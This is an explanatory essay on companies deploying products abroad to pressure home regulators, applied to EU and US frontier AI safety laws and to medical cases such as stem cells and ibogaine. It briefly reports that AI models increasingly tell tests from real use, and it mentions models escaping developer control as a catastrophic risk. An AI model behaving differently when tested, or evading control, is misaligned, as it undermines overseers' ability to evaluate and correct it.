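# Offshore Deployment and Domestic Political Pressure as a Route Around AI Safety Rules

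## What the two-step route is and which AI rules it could target

When a law would forbid a new product, delay it or make it expensive, a company can take a two-step route. It launches the product somewhere the law does not apply, then uses the results to argue for weakening or removing the law where it does. Companies have tried versions of this in medicine, finance and transport. The route now matters for artificial intelligence because the European Union and three American states have written binding safety rules for the developers of the most capable AI models.

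The home jurisdiction is the place whose rule the company is targeting, and the host jurisdiction is the place where it launches first. The company may be based outside the home jurisdiction. For example, when an American developer keeps a product out of Europe in the hope of changing European law, the European Union is the home jurisdiction.

In a hypothetical example of the two-step route, a company builds an AI system that examines photographs of skin infections and prescribes antibiotics without a doctor. Its own country requires a doctor to sign every prescription. A neighboring country does not, so the company launches there, and 200,000 people use the service over eighteen months. The company publishes waiting times and satisfaction scores. Newspapers at home report on the service, and patients' groups ask why their members still wait three weeks for an appointment. The health minister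 cites the neighbor's experience and drops the signature requirement for skin infections.

If the company in that story served the neighbor's patients and took the revenue but made no political effort at home, it would be engaging in regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where or how to operate so that a stricter rule does not apply, without trying to change it. Some companies may start that way and turn to politics later, once they have results worth showing, so the definition depends on what a company does, not on what it originally planned.

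In ordinary lobbying, the company would meet the minister with forecasts and commissioned studies but no running service anywhere. The two-step route nearly always involves some lobbying, but it adds a working product with a record and users.

The company could also have launched at home without the doctors and dared the ministry to act. The law professors Pollman and Barry list that tactic in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* among the techniques of companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. A regulator can fine or close an unlawful service on its own territory, but it has no grounds to act against a lawful service in a neighboring country. The drawback of launching abroad is that voters at home mostly read about the product instead of using it.

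### Where "outside" can be

The simplest host is a foreign country, as in the example. A company can also use a special economic zone, an area inside a country where the government applies different and usually lighter laws to attract business. A zone may offer rules written largely to suit the company, but it depends on the national government's goodwill.

The deployment can also take place in another state or city in the same federation. Evidence spreads easily between places that share newspapers and a national government, and the national government may itself override state or local rules, which is called pre-emption.

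The remaining form is the withheld release, in which a company delays or refuses to release a product in a regulated market while selling it elsewhere. Much of the pressure comes from people in the regulated market seeing others use something they cannot have. A company may hold a product back because it has not finished the compliance work or because it wants customers to complain to their government, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

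### What has to hold for the route to work

Whatever the host, the same chain has to hold from end to end:

1. A willing host. Some government must allow the product, or at least leave it alone, for long enough to produce results.
2. Results that people at home can see. Short waiting times make a good news story. A slow rise in a rare side effect does not, even when it matters more.
3. A group at home that wants the product. These may be patients, riders or investors, or firms whose foreign competitors already use it.
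4. An official or legislature able to change the rule. A sympathetic minister is little help if the rule sits in a statute that only parliament can amend.
5. An actual change. Hearings and friendly speeches do not count until the text of the rule, or the way officials enforce it, is different.

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each link, given that the earlier links held, so a campaign can look promising at every stage and still probably fail. If every link had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure), all of them would hold about one time in six.

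A rule that loosens after a foreign launch may have loosened for other reasons. Judging a case therefore requires checking whether deployment abroad came first, whether the decision-makers cited it, and what else could explain the change. The order of events is usually easy to establish but proves little alone. A citation is stronger evidence, though officials also cite convenient examples for decisions they have already made, and an example can sway them without appearing in the record. Most of the work is assessing the other explanations. In the invented case, a shortage of doctors or a new government might have ended the signature rule in the same year even without a neighbor's example.

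New York's AI law shows how easily one could misread such a change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments overhauling it a few months later. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's law. California influenced the change through its statute, and Hochul's stated objection concerned the bill's drafting, not anyone's experience with a product released elsewhere.

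### The AI rules at stake in December 2026

In this way, a company could target the AI safety regime, which is the set of laws, regulators and procedures intended to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Four laws make up the core of that regime.

The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of products. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Article 55* requires providers to test these models adversarially, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes that threshold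 as under review.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The risks they address include weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that it delayed key obligations elsewhere in the act, eased requirements for some businesses and added new prohibitions. The rules for listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The timing alone would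 not show that a company caused the delay by keeping a product out of Europe in 2025, though the company could claim it as a victory.

The three American laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

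California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The text archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats those duties and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

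Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and a disclosure filing like New York's. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an outside auditor every year begin in 2028.

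None of the three state laws requires a regulator to judge a model safe before its release. The developer writes its own thresholds, and the state can penalize it for ignoring or misdescribing them. The developer may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this emphasis on transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

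It also leaves less for the two-step route to target. A developer has little reason to go abroad to avoid a published document and a fine that, for a first violation in New York, is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Going abroad may not even take it outside the law, since New York's act covers models that a company develops partly in the state. The route is more likely to target the European duty to mitigate risks, the high-risk rules that have not yet started, or any future law that requires approval before release. California came closer to strict rules in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes that bill as a stricter version of SB 53.

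Agencies in three states will advise on changes to these rules, though only the legislatures can amend the statutes. California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. New York's new office and the Illinois emergency management agency must publish yearly reports with any recommended changes, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. A company with a good record elsewhere could present it to any of these agencies.

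Federal pre-emption of state AI laws would shorten the route. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June 2026, one House member from each party released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Pre-emption of this kind would replace three state rules with one federal rule, so a company would need to persuade one legislature instead of three.

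### Correction or erosion

One argument for calling the route a correction is that regulators hear from people injured by a harmful product they approved, but seldom from people who would have been helped by a useful product they blocked, because those people never had it and may not know what they missed. Deployment elsewhere makes that loss visible. Pollman and Barry see a possible benefit where a law's costs and benefits fall unevenly, as with occupational licensing and restrictive zoning, because a company can organize customers who would never have written to a legislator by themselves. A further argument for AI is that real use somewhere may reveal things that laboratory tests cannot. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

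Critics who speak of erosion can first object that the company selects the evidence. Pollman and Barry expect such companies to use their political power for their own interests, which may not be society's. People harmed in the host jurisdiction also do not vote in the home one. The deeper objection is that a period of deployment abroad can easily miss tail risks, the very rare but very severe harms that the American laws address. If a product has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 98 percent chance that two years abroad would pass without one, and the company could then truthfully report a clean record.

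Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that partly supports each side. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. How useful the host's record is as evidence therefore depends largely on whether the harm that a rule guards against would show up in it. In the invented case, eighteen months and 200,000 patients would probably expose frequent misdiagnosis. They would show much less about antibiotic resistance, which builds up over years and spreads to other countries.

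## Why results abroad might change rules at home

Pollman and Barry studied how American companies such as Airbnb, Tesla and Uber changed the laws they operated under in the 2010s. The companies won largely by turning their customers into a political force. Those customers lived under the laws being challenged, but a company that launches abroad may have no customers at home. It has to persuade people with results instead, so its case depends heavily on what results from another country can prove.

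### How companies turn customers into political support

Established companies mostly lobby to protect their existing businesses, and they tend to do it quietly. The companies in Pollman and Barry's study entered businesses that the law prohibited or did not clearly allow, then publicized the resulting dispute as widely as they could.

The companies usually launched without asking permission. New technology helps because a company can argue that lawmakers did not have phone apps in mind when they wrote the taxi or hotel law. Pollman and Barry concluded that whether such arguments were right was "not a first-order concern" for many of these companies.

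The next aim was to grow "too big to ban" before regulators could react, even at a loss. Selling below cost attracts users who will complain if an official takes the service away. When New York's attorney general declared in 2015 that the fantasy-sports sites DraftKings and FanDuel were breaking the law, both companies pointed to their hundreds of thousands of customers in the state.

The companies also organized those customers. In 2015 Airbnb ran an $8.4 million campaign against a San Francisco ballot measure that would have restricted short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors, and voters rejected the measure by ten points. Advertisements featured residents who rented out space to support elderly parents or pay for childcare. Pollman and Barry write that companies like Airbnb are in a sense "bootleggers who create their own Baptists", a reference to an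 old alliance in American politics in which Baptists supported limits on liquor sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for profit.

These tactics work best for products that let a company add users cheaply and interact with them often. Knowing where users live also helps, because the company can then direct their complaints to the right legislator. Wealthy users are valuable because American policy is most likely to change when high earners want it to, but users with modest incomes are more effective to feature in advertisements.

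The kind of law matters too. A company may treat a fine as an expense, but prison is a real deterrent, and payment companies have been more cautious in states where unlicensed money transfer is a felony. Pollman and Barry also expect companies to do better against state and local laws than national ones, and better in politics than in court. Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court.

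Most of these cases involve famous companies, so they are better evidence of how the tactics work than of how often they succeed. Some expensive campaigns failed, including one in Ohio, where a group spent more than $20 million trying to legalize marijuana and give its backers exclusive growing rights.

### What changes when the launch is lawful and abroad

A lawful launch abroad removes most of the legal danger, which makes the strategy more attractive to established firms. Pollman and Barry thought these firms would often avoid the strategy because they have profitable businesses and reputations to protect.

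The company's political position is weaker, though, because American policy strongly favors the status quo. That bias protects a company already operating at home, since officials would have to take away something people already use. It works against a company that operates only abroad, because if officials do nothing, the rule stays and nobody at home loses anything they had.

The company also has to find people at home who want a product they have never tried. This may be easier for an AI developer that withholds one feature than for a foreign clinic, because the developer may already have millions of customers at home for its other products and can message all of them.

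Distance can also weaken the pressure to change a rule. Uber put pressure on Portland, Oregon, partly by serving its neighbors, but Pollman and Barry found it "harder to imagine" the United States changing a national law because Canada and Mexico had done so. They may have been too pessimistic about foreign examples in general, since critics of American drug regulation used such examples in a national debate for years.

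A company's choice of where to launch also affects the evidence. Pollman and Barry point out that a company facing many state and local governments can start where conditions look best and wait elsewhere. That is sensible business, but it means the host is not typical. A company with several hosts can also publicize the one where things went best.

### The harm that nobody sees

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by rejecting or delaying a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leans heavily toward delaying useful drugs, and that its officials face much criticism for these delays only when patients organize and speak up.

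Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) similarly argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA puts "inordinate emphasis" on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. A 1974 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of effective new drugs then fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib, an online economics library. According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, Peltzman argued that consumers lost substantially more from the slowdown than they gained from the requirement. Critics called the problem the "drug lag".

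*Deadly Overcaution*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute account critical of the FDA, acknowledges that the agency's defenders disputed the size of the effect and thought that protection from unsafe and ineffective drugs was worth more. A count of missing drugs cannot settle that argument, because it does not show how much good each drug would have done.

The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Drug Regulation Act*, a briefing on a reform bill, that drugs many American experts considered safe were available abroad but not in the United States, and that some seriously ill patients were traveling to get them. When a drug was on sale in another country, critics could name it, find people it had treated and estimate what Americans were missing.

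Much of this literature comes from free-market institutes that already wanted lighter regulation, but the basic point does not depend on their politics. Delay can do great harm. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

Studies alone persuaded few officials. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave attempts to measure whether approval was too strict. Pressure grew when people harmed by delay became visible at home. In October 1988, many AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!"

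Four years later, Congress passed a law that required faster reviews in exchange for fees from drug companies (*Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before that law to about 9.9 months in the decade after further reforms in 2012. It is hard to say how much of this the foreign comparison caused, since patients were also organizing and the FDA gained money for reviewers. Congress also kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Peltzman had criticized.

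Results abroad can also strengthen rules at home. Congress passed the 1962 drug requirements after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects there.

### What success stories can show

Suppose a clinic abroad gives 1,000 patients a treatment that does nothing. (All figures here are invented.) The illness comes and goes, so 20 percent of them improve anyway. People who feel better are more eager to talk about it, and 10 percent of them do so publicly, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The public hears from 20 of the 200 who improved and 8 of the 800 who did not. So 71 percent of the stories come from patients who improved, even though the treatment didn't help them.

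If the treatment instead works and doubles the improvement rate to 40 percent, the public hears from 40 people who improved and 6 who did not, so 87 percent of the stories are successes. Stories about a very good treatment are therefore only somewhat more positive than the mostly positive stories about a worthless one.

The general relationship is simple if we use odds, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

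visible odds = true odds × how many times likelier the successes are to speak

In this example, patients who improve are ten times as likely to speak about it as patients who don't. For the useless treatment, the true odds of improvement are 200 to 800, or 0.25, but the odds among patients who speak are 20 to 8, or 2.5.

Nobody outside the clinic knows the multiplier. If 3 of the 800 disappointed patients had spoken instead of 8, the useless treatment would have produced 20 successes in 23 stories, or 87 percent, the same as the treatment that works. Treating more people does not help. With 100,000 patients, the useless treatment would produce 2,800 stories, and 71 percent would still be successes.

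It would help to follow up every patient and compare them with similar people who did not have the treatment. With the useless treatment, 20 percent of both groups would improve, while with the effective one, 40 percent of treated patients would improve compared with 20 percent of the untreated group. With 1,000 people in each group, chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

Patients' stories can also leave out injuries. Suppose the treatment seriously harms 1 percent of patients, or 10 people, and they are as unlikely to speak publicly as the other disappointed patients. The chance that the public hears from none of them is then about 90 percent. Injured patients may well be more likely to speak up, although a private settlement can keep them quiet.

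### What a clean record can show

Complete records would solve the problem of selective stories, but they would still provide little evidence about very rare disasters. Suppose companies abroad have accumulated 500 deployment-years with an AI system, where a deployment-year is one copy of the system in use for a year. No disaster has occurred, and everyone would know if one had.

If the chance of a disaster in each deployment-year is p, the chance of getting through all 500 safely is (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.6 percent, so 0.6 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the risk. Dividing 3 by the number of clean years gives nearly the same answer. The bound is not very reassuring, because if the home country then ran 1,000 copies, a risk that high would mean about six disasters a year.

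The true risk might be much lower. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year, a record of 500 clean deployment-years would occur about 95 percent of the time. At 1 in 1,000, it would still occur about 61 percent of the time, so the record is very weak evidence for one of those risks over the other. It is good evidence against a risk of 1 in 100, at which it would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean deployment-years.

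Even this calculation favors AI companies, because it treats every deployment-year as an independent trial. Copies of the same model share the same flaws. If one kind of attack would make all of them fail and nobody tried it that year, 500 copies running safely may provide little more evidence of safety than one. The record also covers only the model deployed abroad, and the company may want to release a newer one at home.

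Regulators can use a foreign record to settle questions about harms that are common, appear quickly and are easy to trace to the product, as long as someone has counted all the users and found a fair comparison. The home country would still need to check that its users and conditions are similar enough for the answer to apply there.

A foreign record is much less useful for judging the risk of very rare catastrophes, slow damage and harm outside the host country. Pollman and Barry give the example of a town that relaxes its water-pollution rules when most of the pollution flows downstream to other cities. The town's voters may be happy with the result. Similarly, criminals could use an AI system based in one country to attack hospitals in another, and the host country's statistics would not show the harm.

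Supporters of the two-step route can fairly reply that the home regulator has not measured these rare risks either. An unmeasured risk should not justify every rule, however burdensome. But then the argument has to rest on other evidence, such as laboratory tests and near misses, and the company's clean record does little to settle it.

### Why a large market may keep its rules

Influence can also run from the strict country to the permissive one, according to the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect." As Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain it, a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make several versions of its product. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the European Union required it. A company that does this has no less-regulated version abroad to show off.

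Suppose, for illustration, that a company would make $500 million a year in profit from a market before compliance costs, and that compliance costs $50 million a year. Each year the company stays out, it gives up $450 million. Even if staying out for one year were certain to get the rule repealed, the company would need nine years of saved compliance costs to break even.

A company has less reason to comply if compliance would take most of its profit, or if it can withhold one feature and keep its customers. A company whose product is banned outright gives up nothing at home by going abroad. The Brussels effect should therefore protect rules that companies can afford to follow better than it protects bans.

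Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the effect will be strong for AI, partly because companies have already delayed or avoided some European launches. They model regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, including against conduct abroad, and companies can leave the market. The two-step route adds a move in which a company that has left returns with foreign results and asks the government to reconsider its original decision.

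*AI regulation* (2025), the academic article behind that summary, argues that governments and companies face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit the gaps. If each country insists on its own rules, companies may have to build separate products or abandon some markets, which is expensive for everyone. Common rules would help with both problems, but countries have different interests and the stakes are high. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries set their own rules on what matters most to them and cooperate on some of the rest.

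They also warn that rules could converge because companies persuade governments everywhere to weaken them. Even without a successful product abroad, a government might relax its rules because it fears losing investment or falling behind a rival. China may be an example. Its final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing proposed in the draft, and Abiri links changes of this kind to competition with the United States.

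Abiri mainly argues that giving up safety rules to win an AI race is a mistake even if rivals are moving faster. Doing so would make sense only if a lead would last, the rules slow developers down, and being first adds more to national security than rapid, lightly regulated deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. If every country cuts its rules to keep up with the others, they may all end up less safe without any of them gaining a lead.

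The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly good, though it covers a short period. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Abiri accepts that a short lead could still matter if a country could do something decisive with it.

The claim that rules need not slow companies down is weaker. Abiri cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", where firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent, and firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But those firms were probably stronger to begin with, so the investment figure has much the same problem as the clinic's success stories. Abiri also reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed a chatbot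 from the Chinese company Baidu by roughly six months. Good design can clearly reduce delay, but this evidence falls well short of showing that safety rules impose no burden on companies.

This argument is an answer to supporters of the two-step route who are officials wanting to relax a rule because another country is winning, but not to those who are patients wanting a treatment that people across the border already have, because the patients don't care which country is ahead.

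### What each theory predicts

More than one of these theories could be right, perhaps for different products. Cases in which a company kept a product out of a market and later released it there can help tell them apart. If the company released the product under the original rule, it probably complied to gain access to the market. If the rule changed first, the reasons officials gave and the groups that lobbied them can help show which theory applies.

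| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pollman and Barry, extended to launches abroad | Rules change mainly in cities and states, near the host, after people at home organize | National rules change because of distant results, with no organized demand at home |
| Asymmetry of regulatory error | Officials loosen or speed up approval once foreign use shows identifiable people what they are missing | Officials repeatedly hold firm against organized patients with good foreign evidence |
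| Brussels effect | Companies comply with a large market's rules and often sell the same version elsewhere | Companies stay out of large markets until the rules give way |
| Arbitrage and fragmentation (Lancieri and colleagues) | Major markets keep different rules, and officials who weaken them talk about investment and rivals | Major markets agree on common, strict rules |
| Abiri on deregulation | Countries that drop safety rules gain little lasting advantage, and their rivals catch up or deregulate too | A country drops its rules and gains a lasting lead without becoming less secure |

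## Medical treatment abroad: stem cells, ibogaine and gene therapy

American patients have long gone abroad for treatments they could not get at home. In the 1970s many cancer patients went to Mexico for laetrile, an extract of apricot pits. More recently Americans have traveled for stem cells, the psychedelic drug ibogaine, and gene therapies that are supposed to slow aging. American rules or policy later became more favorable to all three. This order of events fits the two-step route, but it is less clear how much the treatment abroad contributed to the changes, or who cited it to argue for them.

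### What approval requires and what right-to-try laws skip

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally tests it on people in three phases. In phase 1, the company gives the drug to a small group to find a tolerable dose and identify common side effects. In phase 2, it looks for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 it usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. The FDA then decides whether the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. Most cell and gene therapies have to go through the same process.

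David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine, reports that only 5 percent of cancer drugs that enter human trials win approval. He also warns against treating phase 1 trials as proof of safety, since some enroll only ten people. A drug that seriously harms one patient in ten would seriously harm no one in about 35 percent of ten-person trials.

The FDA's expanded-access program sometimes lets seriously ill patients get a drug before it is approved. Their doctor applies to the agency, which grants about 99 percent of requests, and the company may charge only its costs. Right-to-try laws let the patient, the doctor and the company skip that application.

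The idea for these laws came from American campaigners rather than foreign clinics. By Gorski's account, executives at Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, in 2012. The institute wrote a model law covering terminally ill patients and drugs that had completed phase 1 trials, and many states copied it. Congress passed a federal version in 2018 for people with life-threatening conditions who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. A state that loosened its rules in the 2020s may simply have been following this campaign.

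### Stem cells

Stem cells can develop into other types of cell. The FDA has approved stem-cell treatments for a few conditions, such as leukemia and lymphoma, but clinics in Mexico, Thailand and the Caribbean sell them for many more.

As health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the podcaster Gary Brecka that stem cells he received at a clinic in Antigua had "enormously" eased his spasmodic dysphonia, a neurological condition that affects his voice. In the same interview, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, Kennedy promised to end what he called the FDA's war with alternative medicine. He said people who want to take an experimental drug "ought to be able to do that," but accepted that "of course you're going to get a lot of charlatans" and that some people would have bad results.

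The FDA is part of Kennedy's department, so probably few foreign clinics have had a patient with more influence over US medical regulation. His voice may well have improved, but the symptoms can vary from day to day, so the stem cells may not be the reason.

A 2025 Florida law, SB 1768, lets doctors perform stem-cell therapies that the FDA has not approved, as long as they are for orthopedics, wound care or pain management. According to WUSF's *Florida lawmakers approve bill to improve access*, the cells must come from facilities registered with the FDA. Doctors must also get signed consent and state in their advertisements that the treatment is unapproved. According to the Florida Senate's *Stem Cell Therapy* (2025), the final votes were 37 to 0 in the Senate and 112 to 0 in the House. The governor signed the bill on 25 June, and it took effect on 1 July.

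Supporters of the bill talked about medical tourism. Florida Politics' *Florida expands access to regenerative medicine with new stem cell therapy law* describes a global industry worth more than $1 billion a year, much of it outside the United States, and argues that patients without access at home are "often forced to travel abroad". The article is promotional and quotes a Florida supplier of stem-cell products. The bill's Senate sponsor, Jay Trumbull, spoke of "opening new markets for Americans to benefit".

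This argument requires less evidence from the foreign clinics than the two-step route usually does. Its supporters had to show only that patients went to Antigua or Tijuana and spent money there, not that they got better. The foreign clinics also stood to gain little, because the law requires cells that American laboratories collect, process and store. Florida's doctors and their suppliers were likely to gain more. That looks more like the competition for investment that Lancieri and colleagues expect than like a company using its foreign results at home.

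Patients also had clinics much closer to home than Antigua. In 2021, Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of California, Irvine, counted 1,480 American businesses selling what he calls "unlicensed and unproven" stem-cell treatments. Florida may therefore have been legalizing an existing local trade more than winning back business from abroad.

A state cannot waive federal law, and the FDA has been winning in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with the agency that a cell mixture California clinics made from patients' own fat was a drug, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. But the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, in *RFK Jr., stem cells for autism, & more clinics*, expects that state law may prevail in practice if the FDA chooses to do nothing.

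Some of the foreign trade is already moving to the United States. Knoepfler quotes a Guardian report that Chadwick Prodromos, the doctor who provided Kennedy's stem cells in Antigua, now offers infusions of umbilical-cord stem cells to autistic children at clinics in Naples, Florida, and Dallas, Texas. Florida's law does not list autism among its permitted uses, but Knoepfler finds that clinics are interpreting the law differently.

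The evidence for treating autism this way is poor. Researchers at Duke University gave 180 autistic children either cord blood or a placebo and found no significant difference in social skills, their main measure. Young children often gain skills over a few months without treatment, so parents can easily credit that progress to an infusion abroad. Knoepfler points out that Duke has since stopped offering cord cells for autism through expanded access.

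Some patients have also suffered serious injuries. In 2017 doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that three women had lost vision after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes. In 2016 the journal published the case of a man who developed a growth on his spine after stem-cell treatment in China, Argentina and Mexico. Such cases usually come to light because another doctor has to treat the patient and reports what happened. They show that the danger is real, but they can't be used to work out how common it is.

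Knoepfler criticizes Kennedy for relying on personal experience and ideology where a health secretary needs data. Knoepfler expects more children to receive unproven cells as a result. He thinks state attorneys general might limit this, since they have successfully pursued stem-cell clinics before and might do so again if families complain, even in states whose legislatures have welcomed the clinics.

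### Ibogaine

Ibogaine comes from the root bark of an African shrub and produces a long, dreamlike state. American law puts it in Schedule I, the most restrictive category for drugs, alongside heroin. Ibogaine can also disturb heart rhythm. The National Institutes of Health briefly funded research on it in the 1990s but stopped because of its "cardiovascular toxicity", Perrone and Kim report in *Trump signs order to hasten review of psychedelics* (2026). They cite a count of more than 30 deaths linked to the drug in the medical literature.

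American veterans went to clinics in Mexico for ibogaine because they had no legal supply at home. Tom Feegel of Beond Ibogaine, which runs a clinic in Cancun, says the company treated 2,000 people in 2025 for $15,000 to $20,000 each. That would bring in roughly $30 million to $40 million. The company also treated about 100 veterans for free.

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford University study, *Magnesium–ibogaine therapy in veterans with traumatic brain injuries* (Cherian, Keynan and colleagues, 2024). It followed 30 men who had served in special operations forces and had a history of head injuries, nearly all mild. Twenty-three had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 15 had major depression. All had chosen to travel to Mexico for the treatment. They took ibogaine by mouth, averaging about 12 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, along with magnesium to protect the heart.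 The researchers assessed them before treatment, immediately afterwards and a month later.

| Average score (lower is better) | Before treatment | One month after |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 30.2 | 5.1 |
| PTSD symptoms | 31.7 | 4.8 |
| Depression | 25.6 | 3.8 |
| Anxiety | 20.8 | 3.9 |

The researchers had chosen in advance the immediate change in disability as their main measure, and the disability score fell from 30.2 to 19.9. The share of men reporting suicidal thoughts fell from 47 percent before treatment to 7 percent a month later. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

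These are very large improvements, but the study had no control group, and the men wanted the treatment enough to leave the country for it. Cherian and colleagues accept that expectation might have produced the benefit, and that other therapies available during the stay in Mexico might have contributed. They doubt that expectation explains everything, because the men also did better on tests of thinking speed and attention, which are less sensitive to placebo effects. However, people also tend to get better at such tests with practice. The team called for controlled trials but warned that it would be hard to hide from patients whether they had taken ibogaine.

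If none of 30 patients has a serious injury, the true rate of serious harm could still be up to about 10 percent, which is very high for a treatment that thousands of people might want. A clinic that treats 2,000 people a year could make that range much narrower if someone independent followed up all of them.

Texas was the first to put serious money into the drug, with a 2025 law that provided $50 million for ibogaine research. Veterans' groups and former governor Rick Perry backed the law. Perry had co-founded Americans for Ibogaine and argued for the drug on Joe Rogan's podcast. The White House fact sheet that later accompanied the federal order, *President Donald J. Trump is Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026), credits Texas with recognizing the drug's potential.

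President Trump signed the order on 18 April 2026. Rogan was in the Oval Office and said he had texted Trump information about ibogaine. By his account, Trump replied, "Sounds great. Do you want FDA approval? Let's do it." Marcus Luttrell, a former Navy SEAL, told the president that ibogaine had "absolutely changed my life for the better".

The order is more cautious than that exchange. The White House's *Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026) directs the FDA to give priority vouchers to suitable psychedelics that the agency has already designated as breakthrough therapies. A voucher can cut the FDA's review from several months to a few weeks. The FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration must also create a way for eligible patients to get psychedelics, including ibogaine, under the federal right-to-try law. The health department must find at least $50 million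 to support states that have or are developing psychedelic programs. Perrone and Kim report that the FDA was also taking steps to allow the first American trials of ibogaine in people.

The order did not approve ibogaine or any other drug and left all of them in Schedule I. It directed the attorney general to review a drug's legal category promptly after successful phase 3 trials, so companies still have to run those trials. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Psychedelics and the Executive Order*, it also gave patients and providers no enforceable rights. Feegel expected insurers to keep refusing to pay, but thought ibogaine had gone "from being fringe and underground to being federally acknowledged". Five months later, *Psychedelics get a hearing at FDA* (Stone and Detrow, 2026) still treated approval of psychedelics as a future event.

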